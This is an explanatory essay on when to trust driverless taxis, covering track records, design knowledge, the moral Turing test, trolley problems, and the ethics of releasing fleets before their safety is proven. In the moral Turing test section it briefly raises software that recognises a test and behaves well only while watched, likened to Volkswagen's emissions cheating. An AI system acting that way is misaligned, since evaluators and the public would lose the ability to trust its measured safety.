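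Durán's view of accuracy is close to that of the critics of trust based on a system's record. He discusses a neural network whose developers claimed it could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán rejects accuracy as grounds for trusting the network because the developers had built in no concept or theory of criminality and had only matched facial features across two sets of photographs. His version of reliabilism therefore includes scientific reasons to expect a method to work.

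He was responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one very serious error can be enough to stop people calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán proposes several ways to decide whether trust should survive such an error:

- Run the algorithm again in similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, suspend trust until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the algorithm. For example, a face-recognition program designed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks.
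- If the original reason for trust was wrong, replace it with a better one.
- If nobody had considered the relevant problem, let experts and others debate it. One program wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because its data listed her pets' medicines under her name.

These responses are sensible when people can survive an error and study it, but they help much less when the first error is the disaster people wanted to avoid. The rule about changed conditions could work in advance, but only if somebody knows that masks matter to face recognition, which is knowledge of scope.

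### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug regulators rely on randomised trials rather than a simple count of how many patients recover. Chance decides who receives the drug, so the two groups are alike on average and a large difference between them probably comes from the treatment. This inference doesn't require a theory of how the drug works. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is weaker, because the company chooses where and when its taxis drive and then has to adjust the human benchmark to match.

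A taxi company could run a trial that randomly assigns each ride request to a human driver or a driverless car. At the rates in Waymo's 2026 data, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 or 4 with driverless cars, which is usually enough to detect the difference. The trial would remove most doubts about the benchmark. But comparing deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles, and the results would apply only to the software and streets in the trial.

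Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way today as it did a century ago, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can become wrong. They imagine a program that treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. This is correct until the factory closes, after which the program recommends unnecessary operations. Doctors may not notice, because they can't tell that a tumour they removed would have been harmless. Drugs can also stop working, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but the drugs themselves aren't modified every few weeks, as software can be.

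Approved drugs can also cause harms that no trial revealed. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has a 74% chance of including no such case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 80 years when researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Scientists had known for about a decade how aspirin relieves pain, but they hadn't been able to use that knowledge to identify the risk earlier.

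Regulators respond by monitoring drugs after approval, and driverless cars have an advantage here. Doctors may never connect a patient's illness with a drug, but a car can record its sensor readings before every crash, and its operator can take the whole fleet off the road within hours. *Trust and resilient autonomous driving systems* (Henschke, 2019) argues for building in such oversight from the start, so that autonomous driving can survive a tragedy and improve after it. But monitoring detects a fault only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed.

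### How far the comparison with licensed drivers holds

People also trust human drivers without knowing how a driver's brain works. A learner may get a licence after a drive of about 15 miles. By the rule of three, 15 miles without a crash shows only that the learner crashes no more than once every 5 miles. American drivers average about 300,000 miles between crashes. Showing that a learner was this good would take about 900,000 crash-free miles, more than most people drive in a lifetime.

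The examiner's confidence has to come from knowing how broadly a learner's abilities apply, and examiners know this from long experience of people rather than from an account of the brain. They know that people who can see one cyclist can generally see others, that people fear injury, and that they understand why a child might run after a ball. Examiners don't need to check whether a learner can see people in yellow clothing, although a vision system that Koopman's team tested had trouble doing so.

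Much of our experience with human drivers is itself a track record. Police and insurers have data on millions of people who passed similar driving tests, so they can predict roughly how often new drivers will crash. No comparable data exist for a new driving system. Trusting it therefore requires either a long record of its own or better knowledge of its design, and passing the short test given to human drivers provides neither.

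An examiner has to test every learner driver, but tests of one self-driving car are informative about every car with the same software and hardware. This also makes single failures more important. Devitt observes that people lose trust in artificial intelligence after one mistake more readily than they do in other people, and gives the example of image software that mistook wavy lines for a starfish. Some of this reaction is reasonable, because the rest of the fleet may share the fault.

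### How much design knowledge different claims need

The amount of design knowledge that people need depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim about a taxi fleet | Least design knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| It had fewer injury crashes than human drivers last year | None, if the counts and the benchmark are sound |
| It will have fewer next year, with the same software in the same cities | Scope: whether anything that affects safety is likely to change |
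| It will have fewer after an update or in a new city | Scope: which differences matter, and how much of the old record still applies |
| It will almost never cause a disaster | The mechanism, at least for the parts that prevent disasters |

A record of reliable performance can't support predictions about new conditions without some knowledge of the design. Bertrand Russell's chicken expected food from the farmer who had fed it every day, until he killed it. Similarly, an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them could fail when the snow was absent. Neither example shows that people need a full account of the mechanism. Doctors used aspirin successfully for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and people are licensed to drive without anyone explaining how their brains work, which suggests that a full account is often unnecessary. Disasters are too rare for any feasible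 record to rule out, but even there engineers may need to explain only one part of a self-driving car, such as a monitor that stops it before deep water.

Companies could publish the conditions their systems are designed for without revealing their code. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose in *Transparency as design publicity* (2020) that developers explain an algorithm as a product with a purpose, stating its goal, the domain in which it applies and how well it achieves the goal there. A robotaxi company might state that its cars are designed for mapped city streets in rain but not in snow, and give the crash rate for each software version on those streets.

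Such a statement can stop being true, as the assumptions behind Ariane 4's software did on Ariane 5. But outsiders can test it directly. If a company says its cars recognise deep water and stop, they can flood a closed road and see whether one of the cars stops.

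## Whether an autonomous system needs an explicit ethical theory

Testers can flood a closed road to find out whether a driverless taxi stops, but somebody must first decide that it should. The last premise of the argument from track record is that the counted failures are the ones that matter, and this premise depends on such decisions. An ethical theory is an explicit account of which actions and risks are right or acceptable, and why. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether driverless cars need one, and whether it belongs in the car's software or with the people who build and regulate the car.

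### Moral choices in a crash rate

Anyone who calculates a crash rate has to choose which harms to include and how much each one counts. Waymo's injury figures, for example, leave out incidents in which its cars illegally passed school buses without hitting a child. A total of injury crashes counts a crash that bruises a passenger the same as one that kills four people.

A total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 900 people in vehicles and 100 pedestrians over some distance, and a driverless fleet injures 400 people in vehicles and 150 pedestrians over the same distance. In both cases, 4% of the injured occupants and 40% of the injured pedestrians are seriously hurt.

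| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 1,000 | 550 | 45% fewer |
| Injuries to people in vehicles | 900 | 400 | 56% fewer |
| Injuries to pedestrians | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| Serious injuries | 76 | 76 | None |

The company could truthfully advertise a 45% reduction in injuries. A regulator who counted only serious injuries would find no improvement, and people who walk everywhere would be worse off. Driving more miles would make all four comparisons more precise, but it wouldn't settle which one regulators should use to decide whether the fleet may operate.

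Waymo's record shows no such shift, since its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. But ordinary design choices can move risk from one group to another. A bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some vehicles, protects the vehicle and makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan) uses this example to introduce the ethics of driverless cars. Similarly, if engineers program a car to brake more gently so that fewer vehicles hit it from behind, it will stop later for people crossing the road. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars distribute risk in this way throughout normal traffic, whether or not their designers intend it.

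The choice of human benchmark is partly moral too. Suppose drunk and exhausted people do 3% of the driving and cause 30% of the injuries. Everyone else has an injury rate per mile of 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or 72% of the average. A fleet that causes 20% fewer injuries than the average driver would injure about 11% more people per mile than sober, rested drivers do. Whether such a fleet is good enough depends on whether people are owed roads safer than today's or the care a competent driver would take.

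### The moral Turing test

Asking people to judge a machine's conduct as they would judge a person's is one way to avoid settling these questions in advance. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner exchanging written messages with it and a person could not tell them apart. In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test.

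*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) describes two main versions of the moral Turing test. In the first, the judge asks only about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell its answers from a person's. This tests how well the machine talks, and someone can talk well about helping others without ever doing it. In the second, the judge reads descriptions of pairs of morally significant actions, one taken by a person and one by the machine, and tries to pick out the machine.

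For a driverless taxi, the descriptions might cover how each driver behaved near a stopped school bus or a slow pedestrian. A taxi could fail by always behaving better than people, because the judge would recognise it by its good conduct. Allen and colleagues therefore also considered asking the judge which agent was less moral.

The moral Turing test is attractive mainly because it doesn't require people to agree on an ethical theory first. People already judge one another largely by conduct, and can often recognise bad behaviour without being able to define it. The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

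But the moral Turing test is also a kind of track record, so it has the same difficulty with rare failures. If a judge finds nothing wrong in 200 descriptions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of such situations in which the machine behaves badly. A taxi fleet that makes half a million trips a week could behave badly thousands of times a week and still be consistent with that result.

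Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to judging machines by imitation at all, even when the judge considers actions rather than conversation. They give three reasons, which apply to cars as follows:

- The machine may deceive the judge. Software that can recognise a test could behave well only while somebody is watching, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions laboratory.
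- It may do the right thing because of inadequate reasoning. A taxi that stops for school buses only because the cars around it have stopped would produce the same descriptions as one that responds to the flashing lights.
- It may match people and still fall short of what it could do. A car that can see in every direction at once might avoid a collision that no human driver could, so behaving like a person would be too low a standard.

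Asking which agent behaved worse doesn't solve the third problem, because the taxi could still pass by behaving only as well as a mediocre driver. A stricter human standard would help, but the judge would still learn nothing about how the machine would behave in situations the descriptions don't cover.

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would state the norms that a system must follow and build it so that its decisions explicitly refer to them. Assessors could then inspect the system's reasoning directly to predict what it will do, rather than infer that reasoning from a sample of its behavior. Under this standard, the taxi's software would have to contain a rule like "stay behind a school bus while its red lights flash", and the car would have to stop because of that rule.

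### Explicit norms in systems that learn

Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that verification is difficult. Verification is most feasible for planning software, where engineers can write the school-bus rule and check every proposed path against it. The engineers might prove that the planner never breaks the rule, although the proof would cover only buses that the perception system reports.

Some developers use examples of driving to train a single neural network to do the whole task, from camera images to steering. In the discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers et al., 2021), Koopman points out that any ethical values in such a system are implicit in its training data. Benjamin Kuipers mentions that drivers in many places often go through traffic lights just as they turn red. A network trained on those drivers could learn the habit even though no engineer had decided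 it was acceptable.

Training data also affect which people a car can recognise. Koopman notes that wheelchair users rarely appear in randomly sampled data. Suppose a test set contains a million pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs. If a vision system misses half of the wheelchair users and one in 2,000 of everyone else, it misses about 1,000 people in total, and its developers could report that it detects 99.9% of pedestrians.

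Engineers can find this fault without knowing how the network works, provided somebody has decided that the system must detect wheelchair users as reliably as other people. They then measure the system's detection rate for each group separately. The norm is explicit and checkable even though it is not stated in the network.

This achieves part of what Arnold and Scheutz want. The developers have to say what they expect of the car, and outsiders can check whether it complies. But nobody can trace a particular decision back to the norm, so confidence about untested situations still depends on how well the tests represent them. The kind of complete verification Arnold and Scheutz describe is not yet feasible for a learned system. A mixed design, with learned perception and explicit rules for the planner or a safety monitor, comes closest to allowing it.

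### The case against building moral machines

Researchers in machine ethics try to give machines their own moral reasoning. Supporters of this work argue that autonomous machines will inevitably face moral situations and could hurt people, and that their makers can't foresee everything the machines will encounter. They conclude that a machine should be able to work out what is right by itself.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute these arguments in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, but its handlers train it to be safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Similarly, lives depend on Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it only advises the human operator, who remains responsible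 for the decision.

They also argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, which is only a small part of ethics. Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody thinks either machine needs moral reasoning. Calling a machine moral could mislead people into believing it cares about them.

They answer the argument from unforeseeable situations by saying that people can restrict where a machine operates. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, often makes moves its designers didn't expect, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go. They conclude that companies should not develop moral machines for sale until somebody gives a better reason for building them.

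Their examples don't fully apply to driverless taxis. With Corti, an operator makes the decision, but nobody confirms a taxi's braking before it happens. An operational design domain can exclude snow or freeways, but not people on a city street. The comparison with a lift is more persuasive, since a lift also moves people without supervision and its safety features involve no moral reasoning. Whether driving is similar depends on how much of it engineers can reduce to rules.

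The law professor William Widen, in the discussion with Koopman and Kuipers, suggests three rules for a driverless car:

1. Obey all traffic laws, except as rule 2 allows.
2. Break a traffic law only if this is necessary to avoid an accident and puts nobody at risk of harm.
3. Within those limits, reduce collisions as much as possible.

Koopman replies that drivers treat traffic laws more like guidelines. If a power cable has fallen across one lane, a sensible driver puts two wheels over the centre line to avoid it. Drivers also do this to give more room to somebody changing a tyre, which Widen's second rule would forbid when no accident is about to happen. The rule is also too strict about risk, because crossing the centre line always carries some risk of meeting another vehicle, and a car that waited until nobody was at any risk would never cross it.

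Engineers could decide when an autonomous car may cross a lane line by setting a limit, such as a chance of collision below one in a million. They would need a reason for choosing that number rather than one in a thousand or one in a billion, but not a general ethical theory that also covers lying or inheritance. Driving examiners don't ask learners which ethical theory they accept, and drivers with very different moral beliefs manage to share the same roads.

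The argument against moral machines is therefore a strong argument for keeping moral reasoning out of the software. But engineers still have to make moral choices when they set the limits, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that machines operate in morally important settings.

### Forced choices

Many discussions of these choices begin with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think pulling the switch is permissible. Philippa Foot introduced such cases in 1967. In the car version, the question is whom the car should hit when every option kills somebody. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put such cases to millions of people in an online poll called the Moral Machine, which varied the victims' ages and other characteristics.

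Several engineers and philosophers think this misdescribes driving. Koopman says cars can't assess traffic or predict injuries nearly well enough to make such choices, and are unlikely to have information about a stranger's age or profession in a crisis. Kuipers adds that a good driver avoids the dilemma by slowing down early on a narrow street where somebody could step out.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, makes the more technical objection that the trolley problem has a single decision with certain outcomes. She expects driverless cars instead to use a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car never knows exactly what is around it, so it assigns a probability to each possible state of the street and updates those probabilities as new readings arrive. It chooses actions one after another, aiming for the highest total reward over time.

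Roff thinks the important moral decisions are the rewards and costs that designers choose. A self-driving car might calculate a 2% chance that an object in the road is a person and a 98% chance that it is a plastic bag, when braking hard could cause a collision from behind. If the designers assign a cost of 1,000 to hitting a person and 10 to braking hard, driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, so the car brakes. If they raise the cost of braking to 30, it drives on. Neither setting looks like a dilemma in the code, but the higher braking cost puts pedestrians in more danger in return for fewer rear-end crashes.

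Forced choices would also be rare. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. Those cases would matter to the people involved, but they would be few compared with the more than one million road deaths each year. At its current pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would meet such a case about once in 60 years, so engineers could learn almost nothing from its track record about how its cars behave in one. If that behaviour matters, engineers have to decide on it in advance.

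Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including the claim that they won't happen. He argues that the cases can inform the ethics of driverless cars, for example by isolating a single moral question. Roff reports a similar defence by the philosopher Patrick Lin, who uses the cases to ask whether the number of victims matters and whether killing is worse than letting die.

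The answers affect decisions about risk even when no death is certain. Suppose that staying in lane gives each of five people ahead a 10% chance of dying, while swerving gives one person on the pavement a 40% chance. Staying in lane leads to 0.5 expected deaths and swerving to 0.4. A designer who thinks that only the expected number of deaths matters would make the car swerve. Lawlor (2021) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should swerve only if it can do so without imposing risks on others, so he would have it stay in lane. He argues this even assuming that it is right to divert the trolley in the original trolley problem.

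Trolley cases are useful for thinking about principles but not for testing machines. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that researchers misapply thought experiments when they use dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions. A test needs a correct answer, and philosophers use dilemmas largely because the correct answer is in dispute. A poll doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures what people prefer, and a majority might prefer to put an unpopular group at greater risk.

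In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) prefers to begin with everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. These situations require exact instructions, and a fleet repeats the same choice many times. Suppose a company's cars pass a partly hidden crossing a million times a year, and slowing down adds five seconds each time. This would prevent one injury a year but take up about 1,400 hours of passengers' time. An individual driver would hardly notice the choice, but the company is setting a policy for everyone who uses the crossing.

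Himmelreich thinks such questions need a political answer rather than a moral one, because people disagree about what is right but still have to share the street. In an article for general readers, he explains that these questions concern a whole city or society, which has to balance competing interests in a way that works for everybody. His argument doesn't refute Keeling's, since a city council deciding about the crossing could still use simplified cases to clarify its principles. But everyday risks deserve most of the attention, because they arise on every trip.

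### Releasing cars before their safety is proven

The decision to release a fleet may be the largest moral choice of all. RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model covers 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

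Releasing autonomous vehicles early could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves considered in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a clear case of "the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

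A much simpler calculation shows why early release does so well:

lives saved = deaths with human drivers × share of driving done by driverless cars × reduction in deaths per mile

Suppose human drivers would cause 35,000 deaths a year (350,000 a decade), which is close to the American figure when Kalra and Groves were writing. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Decade | Early release: share of driving | Reduction in deaths per mile | Lives saved | Waiting: share of driving | Reduction in deaths per mile | Lives saved |
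|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 3,500 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 52,500 | 10% | 75% | 26,250 |
| Third | 60% | 80% | 168,000 | 30% | 90% | 94,500 |
| Total | | | 224,000 | | | 120,750 |

Releasing the cars early saves about 103,000 more lives, even though the cars released later are safer in every decade they are in use. Only 3,500 of those lives are saved in the first decade. Most of the benefit comes from a larger share of people having switched by the third decade.

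The same arithmetic would support releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. If the early cars had 20% more deaths per mile in their first decade, they would cause 7,000 extra deaths, but early release would still save 213,500 lives over the three decades. Kalra and Groves avoid this conclusion by requiring the cars to be 10% safer at release. Nobody could prove that from road deaths before release, because by the formula in RAND's earlier study, proving a 10% reduction would take about 51 billion miles, or 255 years at Waymo's current pace. The decision to release has to rely on injury rates, simulation and confidence in the design.

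The result also depends on how people react. Koopman expects the public and the courts to notice the person killed by a driverless car and overlook the people it statistically saved. If early deaths led to a ban for the whole second decade, and adoption then restarted at 10% of driving with 80% fewer deaths per mile, early release would save only 31,500 lives, about a quarter as many as waiting. Koopman originally thought driverless cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly because of this expected reaction and partly to leave a margin for errors in the safety estimate.

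### Consent and fairness to people on the road

Even if releasing driverless cars early saves more lives, the people who die because of it may not be the people it saves. Pedestrians in the first cities face the risk from the early cars, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere decades later. Those pedestrians can't refuse the risk, as a taxi passenger or a volunteer in a drug trial can. Widen calls this "deployment on hope" and compares it to using people on the roads as guinea pigs.

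Defenders of early release can answer that delay also kills people who didn't consent to it, about 103,000 of them in the first example. Governments license inexperienced 17-year-old drivers without asking pedestrians for consent, and nobody could drive if every new risk required the agreement of everyone it affected.

Part of the disagreement is about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Widen notes that most people would divert the trolley, but almost everyone condemns a doctor who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. Supporters of early release think it resembles diverting the trolley. Critics think releasing cars known to be worse than human drivers is more like the doctor's decision, because the company would be using some people's deaths to make its product safer for others. Trolley cases are therefore more relevant to deciding when to release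 a fleet than to programming how its cars steer.

The objection from consent is weaker when the cars reduce the risk to everyone they affect. A pedestrian who is less likely to be hit has little reason to complain about her level of risk, though she may still want a say in how companies use her street. The objection is much stronger if her own risk rises, as it did in the earlier example even though total injuries fell by 45%. Assessing fairness therefore requires separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and for each city.

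People also need to know what standard a company is applying. In 2021, Widen criticised the driverless-lorry developer Aurora because its stock-market filing didn't make clear whether it would wait until its vehicles were safer than human drivers. He worried that financial pressure could influence the decision. By contrast, the German government's ethics code allows licensing only if automated systems promise "at least a diminution in harm", as Bonnefon and colleagues quote it.

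### Three places for an ethical theory

People who say that an autonomous system needs an ethical theory may be asking for one inside the machine, one held by its makers, or publicly agreed limits on what the machine may do. Different arguments support each:

| Requirement | Best argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A theory inside the machine | Its makers can't foresee every situation | People disagree about the right theory, and nobody could fully check how a learned system applies it |
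| A theory held by its makers | They can't avoid choosing costs, limits and a release date | They may choose values that suit the company |
| Publicly agreed limits on conduct | People outside the car bear risks they didn't choose | Regulators need limits that they can measure |

The case for building an ethical theory into the machine is the weakest. A car that meets something its makers didn't foresee usually needs to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and stop somewhere safe, which doesn't require moral reasoning. Arnold and Scheutz's objections support only norms that designers state explicitly and assessors can check, not a complete theory.

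Makers need an explicit account of their choices partly to keep those choices consistent. Suppose a company's cars slow down at one crossing, which delays passengers by a total of 1,000 hours a year and prevents one injury. They don't slow down at another, where doing so would add 400 hours of delay and prevent two injuries. Slowing down only at the second crossing would be better for both passengers and pedestrians. The company could easily miss this if different teams had set the two speeds and nobody had written down how much delay they would accept to prevent an injury. This account can be much narrower than an ethical theory, because it has to cover only the trade-offs that arise in driving.

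Public limits require even less agreement about theory. Someone who counts expected deaths and someone who believes in individual rights could both accept that a company may not make pedestrians less safe to protect its passengers. The German commission set such limits in 2017. According to Koopman, it prohibited sacrificing uninvolved people and condemned choosing victims by personal features such as age or gender. Kuipers thinks such assurances are necessary for trust. He says he would join other pedestrians in trying to ban cars that could decide to kill him deliberately, whatever their other benefits.

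Some limits are easy to check against a track record. If a regulator requires that injuries to pedestrians not rise, Waymo's 7 injury crashes with pedestrians give a 95% upper bound of about 13, far below the 93 expected of human drivers. The same rule is much harder to check for a small group. If human drivers injure one wheelchair user per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without such an injury to show that it is no worse, which is further than Waymo's taxis had driven by June 2026. A regulator who wants to protect wheelchair users would have to test the car directly, for example by moving a dummy in a wheelchair across a track in front of it.
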